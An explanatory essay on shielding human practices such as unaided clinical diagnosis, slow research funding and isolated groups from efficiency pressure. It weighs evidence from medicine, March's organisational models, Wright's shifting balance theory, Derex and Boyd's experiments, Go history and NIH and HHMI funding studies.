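# Shielding human practices from efficiency pressure as a safeguard

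## What is a protected space?

A protected space is an activity or institution that is at least partly shielded from efficiency pressure by rules or funding. Efficiency pressure is anything that rewards people or organisations for producing more measured output at lower cost, and removes those that fall behind. A university creates a protected space when it gives a historian a permanent post and ten years to finish a book, as does a hospital where doctors work one morning a week without diagnostic software. Both protect a low-efficiency practice, which is a way of doing something that costs more or produces less measured output than an available alternative.

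Some writers want societies to keep such spaces on purpose, as a safeguard. They argue that people who must always compete on speed and cost stop experimenting, let skills lapse, and get few chances to work out what they want.

The proposal has several strands, developed by different people in different fields. Economists have built models in which people give up a skill too easily because others get part of the benefit of keeping it. Students of cultural evolution, the study of how ideas and techniques spread through populations, ask whether groups that copy each other less discover more. Philosophers have argued that people need room to try out ways of living. AI safety researchers worry about gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence without any takeover as institutions come to need them less. Lawyers and computer scientists have catalogued systems that engineers deliberately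 slow down. Doctors have borrowed aviation's habit of practising by hand. Support for one strand does not automatically carry over to another. For example, a finding about how well endoscopists spot growths is very weak evidence about whether a society chooses its values well.

### How the pressure reaches people

Market selection is the most familiar channel for efficiency pressure. A firm with higher costs loses customers and eventually closes or sells up. A slower method can disappear this way even if nobody dislikes it, because the people who use it run out of money.

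Managers can get the same result inside an organisation that no competitor threatens, by tying pay, promotion or budgets to a number. Nobody is then rewarded for protecting what the number leaves out. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) describes how this works at a bank. The usual return-on-investment calculation for automating a job covers cost per transaction, processing time and error rates. It omits tacit knowledge (the judgement that staff build up over years and cannot fully write down), the spare human capacity that cushions a software failure, public trust, and the cost of reversing course if regulators later demand human review. A manager judged only on the usual calculation will automate jobs that a fuller one would leave to people.

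The last channel is imitation of whoever is ahead. Suppose a school drops music and climbs the rankings. A nearby school then drops music too, even though competition wasn't about to force it to close and no bonus depended on the change. Imitation can spread a practice faster than market selection because no organization has to fail first, and it also affects charities and ministries that never face a market. It spreads mistakes too, because imitators see the leader's habits and results but don't know which habits produced the results.

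Shielding a practice from one channel of efficiency pressure can leave it exposed to others. A public hospital with a guaranteed budget is largely protected from market selection, but its managers' careers may still depend on meeting waiting-time targets.

### The four parts, in a hospital

Anyone who proposes a protected space has to specify four things:

1. The activity: what people do inside, and how much of it.
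2. The boundary: the rule that keeps pressure out, and which channels it blocks.
3. The support: who pays for the lower output, in money, time or risk.
4. The return: the rule for what passes back to the rest of society.

In an imaginary hospital, doctors use AI for most diagnoses. The protected activity is diagnosing patients without AI one morning a week. The boundary is a rule that keeps the software off during those mornings and excludes them from throughput targets.

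Support is harder, because on a morning without AI the hospital pays for longer appointments and doctors may miss disease in some patients. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a randomised trial of 685 colonoscopy patients in which doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients with AI and 40.4% without it. The hospital could limit the risk of missed growths by running the software after the doctor has committed to an answer. Arthur Lazarus, a psychiatrist at Temple University, recommends this order to doctors in *Could using AI erode a doctor’s ability to think?*, an article from the Association of American Medical Colleges. This order suits an X-ray, which stays on file, better than a colonoscopy, where an overlooked growth may mean a second procedure.

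Ordinary practice mainly gains two things from the protected space, doctors who can carry on when the software is down and a record of the cases where they and the software disagreed. The rule on how the doctors' unaided results may be used matters as much as the results themselves. If managers may use them to rank doctors, the doctors are again working to a metric and the space no longer protects them.

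*Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study with direct evidence on whether doctors would lose the skill without a protected space. At four Polish centres, 19 experienced endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of unaided colonoscopies in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study was not randomised, and a change in the mix of patients could explain some or all of the drop. So far, the result justifies further research but not much more.

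Several medical groups want clinicians to keep doing some work without AI. *Flight rules for clinical AI* proposes a minimum amount of unaided practice, modelled on pilots who fly by hand when the weather is good or the workload is light. In *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, an interview study in cancer care, staff suggested requiring clinicians to do a certain amount of work without AI. The guidance for ultrasound operators in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* is the most specific. It requires trainees to learn to scan and measure unaided before using AI tools, and qualified staff to rehearse "AI-off" scenarios later. It also acknowledges that there is no direct evidence of skill loss among sonographers.

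Someone also has to decide which jobs to protect. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues, who work at the AI lab of the bank Santander, propose scoring each job from 0 to 1 for the risk of losing tacit knowledge. The score gives a weight of 0.4 to how hard the knowledge is to write down, 0.3 to how irreversible the loss would be and 0.3 to how critical the job is. The bank keeps the human role if the score is 0.70 or more. In one of their examples, a senior job that requires considerable expert judgement, and where errors do serious damage, scores only about 0.56, so the bank could automate it by this measure. The lab's staff chose the weights by internal consensus and tried the method on stylised job profiles. The method is useful because it makes a bank write down its reasons, but it cannot establish that 0.70 is the right threshold.

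The most direct statement of the general proposal is *The Right to Remain Unoptimized* (2026), an unsigned draft essay from April. It calls for "unoptimized zones" and defends them this way: "Not as nostalgia. As infrastructure." Its examples range from schooling that leaves room for inefficient exploration to public institutions with a set allowance of time for deliberation. The essay is fairly concrete about boundaries. Policy would switch off ranking and recommendation systems in certain domains, and the law would recognise institutions that cannot supply continuous machine-readable proof of their value. It also calls for funding for those institutions but does not say who would provide it. It is even vaguer about the benefits, claiming that communities with more variety recover better from shocks but offering only toy simulations and no historical case. According to its heading, the essay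 remains a draft until someone turns the zones into "measurable policy primitives with failure conditions", which is the right requirement, though an awkward one for an essay against measurement.

### Neglect, design and doing things for their own sake

A slow practice may not be worth protecting. A hospital may still use fax machines only because nobody got round to replacing them, which is waste through neglect. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (Yao, 2026) uses the term "exclusionary friction" for needless paperwork, inaccessible interfaces and opaque appeals, which most burden people with little time or money. It contrasts this with "formative friction", such as asking people to compare alternatives before they accept a recommendation. Defenders of protected spaces don't need to defend exclusionary friction, but institutions that want to be left alone have an incentive to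 blur the distinction.

Other inefficiency is there by design. The law professor Paul Ohm and the computer scientist Jonathan Frankle gave it a name in 2018. A system is desirably inefficient, according to Ohm and Frankle, in *Desirable Inefficiency*, when it spends more time, energy or space than a basic problem requires in order to solve a related, enhanced problem. Their best example is the stock exchange IEX, which sends all trading messages through 38 miles of optical fibre coiled up in a box the size of a shoebox. The coil adds a delay of 350 microseconds. The basic problem is to pass information between traders and the exchange, and the coil makes the exchange worse at it. The enhanced problem is to do so fairly, without letting the fastest traders see an order coming and move the price first. (High-frequency traders answer that IEX is the unfair party, since they paid for their speed.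 Designing for a value does not settle whose value it is.)

Ohm and Frankle acknowledge that economists object to the word "inefficiency" here, because they see the coil as the efficient solution to the enhanced problem. Ohm and Frankle keep the word because there is an obvious, faster solution to the basic problem, and programmers learn from their first course to prefer it. The economists' objection is also valid well beyond stock exchanges. If efficiency means getting as much as possible of what one truly wants from limited resources, nobody can sensibly want less of it. Efficiency pressure therefore has to be defined in terms of measured output. Where the measure captures everything that people care about, including later effects and effects on others, a protected space adds nothing.

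People also keep some practices for their own sake. An amateur choir sounds worse than a recording and takes up every Tuesday evening, but the members do not mind, because they came to sing. Yao makes the related point that some goods disappear with the process even if the result remains available, and gives the example of a seminar where students learn how reasons change when someone objects to them. But the seminar has a benefit that outlasts it, and a choir does not need one to be worth keeping.

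One way to tell these cases apart is to imagine offering a cheaper method with the same result. Fax machine users would lose nothing by switching. IEX should accept if the cheaper method is also fair, but the choir would decline. The hospital's unaided mornings are like the IEX coil, because the hospital ought to buy a simulator instead if it kept doctors just as sharp. In the AAMC article, Robert Wachter, chair of the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, points out that airline pilots already have to pass simulator tests every six months.

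A practice kept on purpose can also become one kept through neglect as circumstances change. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, Chehade says, the technology can deal with many of those complications without open surgery. This is one surgeon's memory, with no outcome data. Still, a hospital that had drilled every surgeon in the old technique might have spent a lot on a skill that few of them needed.

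### What protection is supposed to achieve

Four separate claims stand behind the word "safeguard", and any of them could be true while the others are false.

Protection might aid discovery. People divide their effort between exploration, trying unproven options, and exploitation, using the best option they know. Efficiency pressure favours exploitation because its benefits come sooner. A firm or a scientific field can then settle on a local optimum, a solution that every small change makes worse although a better one exists further away. To reach the better solution, people need slack, which is time, money or tolerance for failure beyond what they need to survive present competition. The blogger Scott Alexander discusses slack in a well-known essay.

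A protected space might also preserve a fallback, a practice that people keep in working order for use when the usual system fails. The fallback's option value is what it is worth to people to keep it available, even if they never use it. Chehade's story shows that this value can fall to nothing. A protected space might also preserve adaptive capacity, which is broader than any particular skill and means people's ability to diagnose an unfamiliar problem and change their way of working. *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity* (Battu, 2026) models this ability as a stock that exploratory work builds up and pure routine runs down. When people search for an answer, they also gain some ability to find the next one. Part of this benefit goes to their colleagues and the people they train, which makes it an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who make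 the decision. Users who ignore this externality adopt more AI than would be best for society. Battu derives this result mathematically, assuming that AI replaces people's own search. If the software instead prompts them to search more widely, it increases their adaptive capacity.

The third claim concerns value drift, a change in what a person or society values that nobody chose and that they might not endorse. John Stuart Mill wanted room for experiments in living, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has argued for separating deliberation from competition. Both suggest that people need some shelter to find out what they care about. Yao adds that setting goals is a skill, which people may lose if software keeps supplying goals that are ready to execute. Yao argues this conceptually and does not measure any such loss.

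The most ambitious claim for protected spaces is that they would preserve human influence and so slow gradual disempowerment. People who can still do the work can check it, refuse it or take it back. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that a formal right to intervene is worth little to people without the skill and knowledge to use it. But skill may not be enough. A dozen doctors who can diagnose unaided give their hospital a fallback, but it is far from obvious that they gain any say over how the hospital runs.

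These aims also require different boundaries. A fallback that nobody tests may not work when the software fails, so the hospital has to measure how its doctors perform without AI. But people who want shelter to work out what they value may need to go unmeasured altogether, so it would be hard to meet both needs in a single space.

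## How could less efficiency pressure lead to better discoveries?

The theory behind the discovery claim treats a problem as a landscape. Each point is a possible solution, similar solutions lie close together, and the height of a point is how well that solution works. Improving a design by small changes is like walking uphill. A walker who takes only upward steps will stop at the top of the first hill, a local optimum, even if there is a higher hill across the valley. To reach the higher hill, the walker would have to go downhill first, which means accepting worse solutions for a while.

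Strict efficiency pressure rules out improvements that make things worse at first, because it removes whoever is worse now. In Slate Star Codex's *Studies On Slack*, Scott Alexander imagines a planet of eyeless animals where an eye has three parts that must evolve in a fixed order. Each part makes the animal need 1% more food, and the parts are useless until all three are present. An animal with a complete eye would outcompete all the others. But an animal with only the first part is still blind and needs more food, so if the least fit always die, its line ends before the second part can evolve. When a disaster leaves plenty of food for the survivors, luck matters more, and a few animals with a useless part live long enough to have descendants with the second part and eventually the third. Weaker selection can therefore sometimes produce fitter animals.

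The planet has to be imaginary because real eyes probably did not evolve this way. Alexander notes that, according to scientists, each step towards a real eye had its own benefit. The argument for slack only applies where a half-finished improvement is worse than none.

### A hundred long projects

Research funding can have the same structure. Suppose a funder starts 100 long projects, of which 5 are sound, meaning they would pay off if finished. Each project has three equal stages, with a review after each of the first two. Halfway through, no project has anything to show, so the reviewers cannot tell which are sound. The table gives the average number of projects that survive both reviews.

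| Share of projects each review spares | Sound survivors | Unsound survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 60% | 1.8 | 34.2 |
| 100% | 5 | 95 |

More slack leads to more discoveries but also more wasted work. At 10%, the funder would have to run the programme twenty times to expect one success. At 60%, it can expect nearly two successes from a single run, along with 34 projects that take years and fail. In every row, 5% of the surviving projects are sound, because being equally lenient towards all projects cannot raise that share.

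The effect also compounds with each round of review, so strict reviewing does the most damage to the longest projects. A review that spares six times as many projects leaves 36 times as many after two rounds, and would leave 216 times as many after three.

The strict funder spends less, paying for 111 project-stages against 196 at the 60% rate. But it pays for 2,220 stages per success, compared with about 109 for the lenient funder. If a success is worth less than 109 stages of work, neither programme is worthwhile.

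Better judgment can work better than extra leniency. If reviewers could spot enough early signs to spare 80% of sound projects and only 20% of unsound ones, 3.2 sound projects would survive, along with 3.8 unsound ones. That is more discoveries than the 60% rule produces, with about a ninth of the failures. A funder should therefore ask whether its reviewers can judge unfinished work before it decides to judge less, because the case for slack is strongest where they cannot.

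### Why organisations drift towards what they know

The funder in the example chose how strict to be, but organisations tend to become too strict even when nobody chooses it. The organisation theorist James March argued in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991) that the returns from exploration are slower and less certain than those from exploitation, and often go to a different part of the organisation. An organisation that learns from its results will therefore mostly learn to exploit. Practice strengthens this tendency, because as people get better at a familiar method, they get better results from it and use it more. They can become so good at an inferior method that it gives better results than a superior one nobody has practised.

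March illustrated the problem with a simulated organisation of 50 people. Reality consists of 30 facts, each either 1 or –1, and people start with a random belief or no opinion about each. The organisation has an official code of beliefs, which starts blank. In each round, people may switch to the code's position on a fact, while the code may move towards the majority view among people who are right about more facts than the code is. Nobody observes reality directly. Eventually everyone agrees with the code, rightly or wrongly, and learning stops.

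March averaged 80 runs for each setting and found that organisations ended up knowing more when their members adopted the code slowly. Slow learners keep their unusual beliefs long enough for the code to pick up the correct ones. The best results by far came from a code that learned quickly from people who learned slowly. This suggests that protecting dissenters works best when the rest of the organisation quickly adopts what they get right.

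Before everyone converges, most of the gains come from slow learners but go to fast learners. March points out that nobody has an obvious personal incentive to be slow. Because of this externality, an organisation may have too few slow learners if people choose for themselves how fast to learn.

New recruits can also supply variety. They know less on average than the people they replace, but moderate turnover still improves the code when members conform quickly. When members already learn slowly, turnover makes the code worse, because the organisation already has more variety than it uses. March then gave each fact a 2% chance of flipping in each round. With no turnover, the code's accuracy rose for a while and then fell to the level of chance, because members who all agreed could no longer learn from each other. Replacing a tenth of the members each round prevented this decline.

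These results depend on the generous assumption that the organisation can reliably identify the people who know more than the code contains. Real managers often can't tell a useful dissenter from someone who is merely wrong, and the simulation does not show how much of the benefit would remain if they had to guess.

### How much pressure, and when

Exploration on its own also fails, as in the organisations March describes, which have many undeveloped ideas and too little skill at any of them. Without any competition on Alexander's planet, a few animals might drift into having eyes, but eyes would never spread through the species. Some pressure has to remain for good solutions to displace worse ones.

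The pressure can also vary over time, as it does in simulated annealing, a method that computers use to search for good solutions. The program makes random changes to its current solution and keeps every improvement. It sometimes keeps a worse result too, with a probability that falls as the result gets worse and as the program's setting gets stricter. At a very strict setting, the program gets stuck on the first solution that no single change improves. At a very lax one, it wanders almost at random. So it starts lax and tightens gradually. *A Critique of Sewall Wright's Shifting Balance Theory of Evolution* (Coyne, Barton and Turelli, 1997) explains that this method is guaranteed to find the best solution if it tightens slowly enough, but adds that there is no reason to think natural populations follow such a schedule. An institution could try to follow one by protecting work early and testing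 it hard later.

The Slate Star Codex essay interprets the history of the car industry this way. Japan's high tariffs after the Second World War gave Toyota and Nissan time to develop their own methods. America's tariffs were low enough for the resulting cars to win customers there, which eventually pushed American firms to adopt Japanese practices. Alexander presents this as an amateur's understanding and invites corrections. Even if the history is right, it is one success picked in hindsight and doesn't show how many sheltered industries stayed bad.

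The form of competition matters as well as its strength. In March's second model, organisations compete for first place. The one with the higher average performance has the advantage against a single rival, but when there are many rivals, a volatile performer can win more often than a steady one with a better average. The average stops mattering as the number of rivals grows without limit. Volatility hurts organisations that are trying not to come last. Efficiency pressure removes those that fall behind, so it mostly rewards reliability. A society might therefore get more exploration by offering large prizes for coming first, without sheltering anyone from competition.

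More slack produces better science only when the researcher already cares about science. In the comments on the Slate Star Codex essay, a reader called phi objected that a selfish researcher with no slack churns out fashionable papers, while the same researcher with a job for life plays video games. Animals don't need a motive, because mutations happen to them anyway. Anyone designing a protected space for people therefore has to consider whom to admit.

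### When protection only delays

All of this assumes a rugged landscape, one with many separate hills. Ruggedness comes from parts that depend on each other. In a model by the biologists Stuart Kauffman and Simon Levin, summarised by Coyne and colleagues, each of N genes contributes to fitness in a way that depends on K others. When K is zero, each gene can be improved separately, so the landscape has a single peak and selection always reaches it. As K rises, local optima multiply, and the nearest one gets worse until it is hardly better than a random combination.

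On a smooth landscape with one peak, shelter from competition only delays the same outcome. Suppose a variant leaves 1% more offspring than its rivals in each generation. It takes about 920 generations to grow from 1% of the population to 99%. If protecting the rivals halves that advantage, the same growth takes about 1,840 generations.

The funding example changes in the same way if sound projects visibly do better at every stage. A strict funder keeps all 5 sound projects and drops the 95 unsound ones at the first review. A funder that also spares 60% of the lagging projects at each review ends up with the same 5 sound projects and 34.2 unsound ones, so its leniency doesn't save any additional sound projects.

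The theory also assumes that people keep what they gained in the first stage while they work on the second. If a laboratory loses its half-finished work whenever a researcher leaves, ten protected years may produce only a series of first attempts. The theory further assumes that a later test identifies the successes. Without one, nobody can tell the 1.8 sound projects from the 34.2 unsound ones, and the rest of society has no good reason to adopt any of them.

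It is often hard to know in advance whether a landscape is rugged. A team that has failed for five years may be crossing a valley toward a better solution or just failing, and people inside a protected space have an obvious interest in believing the first explanation.

### Sewall Wright and the critics

The landscape idea comes from the geneticist Sewall Wright, who thought that selection alone would leave a species stuck on the nearest peak. In a 1932 paper that Coyne and colleagues quote, Wright wrote, "To evolve, the species must not be under strict control of natural selection."

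Wright's answer was the shifting balance theory, which describes a large species divided into many small, partly isolated groups. In a small group, chance can change how common a gene is, even against selection. This genetic drift occasionally carries a group down into a valley and across it. Selection then takes the group up the new hill. The successful group grows, and its migrants spread the better combination of genes through the species.

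Wright (1942), in *Statistical Genetics and Evolution*, gives an example much like Alexander's eyes. Each of two genes is a disadvantage of 0.001 on its own, but together they give an animal an advantage of 0.01. Wright calculated that a group of 1,000 stays close to the rest of the species if immigrants make up 1% of it in each generation. At 0.1%, most groups keep the old genes and an occasional one switches to the better pair. At 0.01%, most groups end up with the better pair. Isolation helps groups find the combination, but it also slows the migration that would spread it. Drift also tends to leave very small groups with harmful genes, and they may die out. Wright concluded that evolution advances best when these forces are in balance.

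The theory was popular for decades, though Crow (1994) described it as still controversial in the memoir *Sewall Wright*. Coyne, Barton and Turelli then argued that it explains little about how adaptations arise. Some of their objections are directly relevant to protected spaces.

First, crossing a valley by luck is very unlikely unless the group is small or the valley is shallow. The chance falls exponentially with group size multiplied by the strength of selection against the intermediate form. If a gene lowers fitness by 1% in animals with one copy and does no harm in animals with two, a group of 1,000 is about 8,000 times less likely to switch to it than a group of 100, counting only the exponential term.

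The critics also doubt that species often need to cross valleys. A ridge may connect two peaks, so that every intermediate form is good enough to survive. Fossils show workable intermediates between the jaw joints of reptiles and mammals, even though that change might have looked impossible without a loss of fitness. The environment can also change until the old valley becomes a slope that a species can climb through selection. Similarly, a firm might find something to sell at every stage of a long project, or a crisis might make an established method useless, and neither case requires a protected space.

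They consider the last step, spreading the discovery, to be the weakest. Drift works best in small, thinly populated areas, but genes tend to flow from crowded areas to sparse ones. Even modest barriers can trap a new combination of genes where it arose, and interbreeding can break it up before it becomes common. Human discoveries may spread more easily, since a firm can copy a whole production system at once. But an isolated institute that finds something valuable still has to get people in the busy centre to pay attention.

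Coyne and colleagues accept that Wright's whole process can work in principle. In their own model, intermediate migration gives the highest average fitness, though only under a limited range of conditions. But they could not find an adaptation in nature that clearly needed Wright's process, or a breeding experiment in which divided populations responded better to selection than one large population did. They treated ordinary selection as the default explanation, and the philosopher Plutynski notes in *Parsimony and the Fisher–Wright debate* that their side appeals explicitly to parsimony. Parsimony is a reasonable way to choose between explanations, but it does not prove that Wright's process never happens.

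Wright's defenders, including the biologists Michael Wade and Charles Goodnight, answered that natural populations are often divided, genes do interact, and selection between groups works in the laboratory. Coyne, Barton and Turelli (2000), in *Is Wright's Shifting Balance Process Important in Evolution?*, replied that support for these parts is not evidence for the whole process, which also needs drift, selection and migration to be finely balanced. Goodnight and Wade (2000) responded again in *The Ongoing Synthesis*. According to Coyne, in *Teaching Evolution*, the original critique persuaded Crow, Wright's former colleague, to stop accepting the theory.

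The dispute doesn't undermine the logic of local optima, but it means that nobody can cite evolution as proof that shelter produces better solutions. Even if Wright had been proved right, that wouldn't have settled the question for people, because they can sometimes foresee a better solution before they reach it. As the Slate Star Codex essay observes, an inventor can describe a three-stage plan to investors and live on their money until the third stage makes money, which no animal can do. Markets therefore already supply some slack. The case for protecting exploration by rule or public funding is stronger where investors cannot judge the plan, or where most of the benefit would go to people who never pay them.

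## Do sheltered people and groups discover more?

Shelter can mean two things, and researchers have mostly tested them separately. One is isolation from other people's solutions, which stops people copying whoever is ahead. The other is freedom from being judged on results, at least for a while, so that people don't lose their pay or their job if they fail. It's possible to have either kind without the other. A tenured professor can still read every new paper and work on whatever is popular, while a start-up in a remote town may know nothing about its rivals and still go bankrupt within a year.

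Researchers have studied isolation through laboratory experiments, computer simulations and the history of the board game Go. They have studied freedom from judgement mostly among scientists, because scientists' grants and contracts differ in how soon somebody checks the results. None of these studies tests a whole society or varies both isolation and freedom from judgement.

### Six people and a virus

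Derex and Boyd (2016) tested isolation directly in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*. They put 144 students in Montpellier into groups of six to play a computer game about finding a remedy for a virtual virus. Each player had 72 trials of 25 seconds, and in each trial combined three ingredients and then saw a score for the result.

Players started with six ingredients, which allow 56 combinations. Two of these unlocked a new ingredient, one at the start of path A and the other at the start of path B. The best combination that used a new ingredient unlocked the next one on the same path, and scores rose with each level. To get beyond the third level, a player had to combine the third ingredient from path A with the third from path B.

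Derex and Boyd let everyone in 12 groups see the combinations and scores of all five other players after every trial. They divided each of the other 12 groups into three pairs, and for the first 36 trials these players saw only their partner's results. After that, players took turns spending three trials with another pair, so that the visitor and the pair could learn from each other's discoveries.

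| Share of groups that found | Fully connected | Partially connected |
|---|---|---|
| The third ingredient on path A | 50% | 91.7% |
| The third ingredient on path B | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Both | 0% | 58.3% |

Seven of the partially connected groups found both ingredients, and all seven then combined them. If connection made no difference, a gap of seven groups to none would occur by chance less than once in 200 repetitions.

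The fully connected groups did better at first because good ideas spread fast. In almost 70% of cases, players adopted a useful new ingredient within two trials of its discovery. But this soon put the whole group on one path, and anyone who went back to start the other would have scored less for a while. Copying alone trapped these groups on a local optimum, and they reached their best result after only 35 trials on average.

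Derex and Boyd paid each player according to their own total score, so exploring cost people money in both kinds of group. The partially connected groups discovered more, although they were judged on results just as the others were. The experiment therefore supports keeping groups apart for a time, but it didn't test whether people explore more when their pay doesn't depend on results.

These results don't support permanent isolation either. The partially connected groups pulled ahead only after the visits began, and no pair stayed isolated for the whole game.

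In three of the five partially connected groups that failed, all three pairs had taken the same path, so visitors had nothing new to offer. Chance would produce about that many, since three pairs choosing between two paths by coin toss will all match a quarter of the time. In the other two groups, the pairs started on different paths, but those with lower scores switched to the leading path after contact, and the variety was lost before anyone could use it. Someone who sets up several protected spaces faces both problems. The spaces may all try the same thing, and if they don't, the others may switch to whatever has worked best so far once they meet.

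Derex and Boyd also designed the game so that the highest scores required both paths. Their result shows that ordinary copying leads people into this kind of trap when one exists, but not how often real technologies contain such traps.

### When separation helps and when it hurts

In an earlier experiment, Mason and Watts had participants search a two-dimensional map for the most rewarding position. By contrast, better-connected groups did better in this experiment, even though the landscape was rugged.

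Derex and Boyd attribute the difference to how far players could move in a single step. On the map, a player could move from any position to any other, so a group stuck on a low peak could always reach a higher one with a lucky guess. Choosing a site for a shop is more like this. In the virus game, guessing could not reach the best combinations, because their ingredients did not exist until somebody had worked through the earlier stages. Developing a new kind of engine is more like that game.

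If this explanation is right, separation is justified only when the landscape is rugged and the work is cumulative, with each step making the next possible. The explanation is plausible, but Derex and Boyd arrived at it by comparing two published experiments, and didn't run both tasks with the same kinds of group.

The virus game also left out forgetting, since players could look up how to make any ingredient that they or their contacts had found. In real life, small groups lose skills. *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018) included this problem in a computer simulation of 600 people who invent techniques, copy the best ones in their own group and occasionally visit another group. Copying sometimes leaves the learner with a simpler version, especially when the technique is complex. A new technique is more likely to survive in a large group because more people see it and at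 least one of them is likely to learn it properly.

The best structure depends on how much variety an invention requires. In the model, someone improving a technique at level *C* must already know at least *C* to the power *r* different techniques. A person who has followed a single path to level 5 knows five techniques.

- When *r* is 1, five techniques are enough. Variety has no special value, and one undivided population does best.
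- When *r* is 1.3, the person needs eight techniques, so some must come from other paths. Five groups of 120 do best.
- When *r* is 1.6, the person needs 13. Ten groups of 60 do best.

Sixty groups of ten never did best, because groups that small could not retain complex techniques. Frequent visits also reduced the benefit of separation, because they made the groups alike before they had developed anything different.

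These results follow from the model's assumptions. Derex and colleagues built the need for variety into the model, and nobody knows the value of *r* for medicine or engineering. The simulation gives a reason to expect that some degree of separation is best, but we can't use it to work out what that degree is. It also suggests that very small protected spaces are risky, because ten people keeping a complex craft alive on their own may lose it through ordinary mistakes in teaching, even with secure funding.

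### Four centuries of Go

Records of Go games show how real people have copied and invented over a long period. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) analysed 118,348 games between human players from 1600 to 2024, concentrating on the first two moves because they largely determine what kind of opening follows.

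Players have used 256 different pairs of first moves, but the eight most common pairs account for 90% of games. Beheim therefore measured diversity as an effective number, which is the number of equally popular openings that would give the same variety. It is about 11 for the whole database. To compare periods fairly, Beheim repeatedly sampled 100 games from each.

The diversity of openings rose and then fell as the number of players grew. It peaked in the early 1980s, when there were about half as many players as today, and the largest populations had the lowest diversity. After the Second World War, openings were most varied when players belonged to many small communities, and variety declined as these gave way to a few large ones.

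A connected community can lose an option quickly. In 1996, for example, Go Seigen, one of the strongest Go players of the twentieth century, criticised a particular eighth move in one opening. The move had been gaining popularity and had a respectable win rate, but it vanished from professional play soon afterwards. He may have been right, but few professionals went on testing the move.

The pattern fits the idea that partial separation preserves variety, but it is weak evidence that separation is the cause, because the number of players changed along with wars, air travel, the internet and a new rule that gives the second player extra points. Beheim's graph of diversity against population also leaves out one extreme case, a very diverse period before 1945 for which the database has only 197 players. With it included, the peak in diversity at a medium population looks less clear.

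Variety may also have fallen partly because players discovered that some openings were worse and dropped them, so less diversity does not necessarily mean less discovery. Go programs that taught themselves without studying human games ended up playing many of the same openings as people, which suggests that professionals had not been stuck on a poor local optimum.

The boldest experimenters in Go were not free from judgement either. Kitani Minoru and Go Seigen, who contributed much to the burst of new openings around the early 1930s, were young professionals at a time when top players competed for prestigious titles and newspapers printed their games. The history of Go is therefore evidence about isolation, but it does not support the claim that people need relief from competition before they will experiment.

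Superhuman AI had a surprisingly small effect on Go openings. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, and serious players were soon studying with similar programs. The variety of openings increased moderately, though it might have collapsed if everybody had copied the same program. The mix of openings changed sharply in 2018, but within a few years the rate of change had returned to its level before AlphaGo. No major new family of openings appeared, though one popular family lost some of its continuations.

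Go is a favourable case, however, because human tournaments continued, and players used AI as an adviser without being replaced by it. Beheim also excluded every game in which a program played. A bank that replaces its analysts with software has no equivalent of these tournaments to keep people inventing.

### Do reviewers punish risk?

Freedom from judgement can improve discovery only if judges discourage something valuable. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) looked at whether reviewers penalize risky projects at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. They examined 103,164 funding cycles of its standard project grant, the R01, and of equivalent grants between 1980 and 2015. When a cycle ends, the scientist can apply for another, and a panel of experts scores the application.

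Azoulay and Greenblatt measured risk in four ways and compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth:

- Grants that had produced extreme results, either breakthroughs or failures, had a renewal rate 9.5 percentage points lower.
- For research that disrupted existing knowledge, the gap was 11.1 points.
- For scientists who had moved away from their earlier work, it was 6.9 points.
- For scientists working on topics unlike those of their peers, it was 4.0 points.

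In relative terms, these gaps reduce the chance of renewal by roughly 10% to 24%.

Funders should stop supporting some failures, but Azoulay and Greenblatt give two reasons to think this penalty is too harsh. It appears steeper for novel research, where exploration should be most useful. And among the grants that panels renewed, the riskier ones produced papers that patents cited more often, as one would expect if panels held risky work to a higher standard. The data cover only grants that had already been funded once, so they leave out ideas that panels rejected at the start and those that scientists never dared to propose.

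Novel research, by contrast, had a higher renewal rate. A scientist can try something new that is fairly sure to work, or take a big risk on a familiar question. Evidence that shelter makes research more novel therefore doesn't show that it makes research riskier.

### Funding that tolerates early failure

The best-known evidence on relief from judgement comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder that gives its scientists long support and lets them choose their own research. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 HHMI investigators, appointed from 1993 to 1995, with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prizes early in their careers. NIH grants at the time had short review cycles, predefined deliverables and little tolerance for failure.

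According to a critique on the blog Nintil, the paper's preferred estimates are that HHMI support increased a scientist's publications by 39% and publications in the most-cited 1% by 96%. It also led to 35% more flops, meaning papers with fewer citations than the scientist's least-cited work from before the appointment. The theory of exploration predicts more hits and more flops. The increase in flops is particularly interesting because choosing better scientists would not obviously cause it.

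Nintil's main objection is that HHMI chose better scientists. Before their appointment, the HHMI scientists already had on average 2.28 times as many papers in the top 1% as the comparison group. Azoulay and colleagues adjusted for past publications, funding and other recorded differences. But HHMI's judges interviewed candidates and could learn things that weren't in any database, and the paper's statistical model explained only 16% of the variation in who was appointed. Luck may also explain some of the comparison group's early prizes. Those scientists' results would then have fallen back towards the average while the HHMI group's kept improving, and the difference would look like an effect of HHMI funding.

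The size of the effect is uncertain too. The 96% comes from a method that Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge is more prone to bias when the groups were already on different trends. Their alternative method gives 43%. The smaller figure is safer to quote, although it would still be a very large effect if selection did not explain it.

Even a perfect comparison would measure the combined effect of several things, because HHMI appointments brought generous funding as well as freedom and required scientists to spend three-quarters of their time on research. HHMI also continued to judge its scientists. The first review was lenient and mainly checked that they had started new and uncertain projects, while the second depended much more on performance. Those who failed a review received two more years of funding. This arrangement is close to the early protection and later testing that the theory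 recommends.

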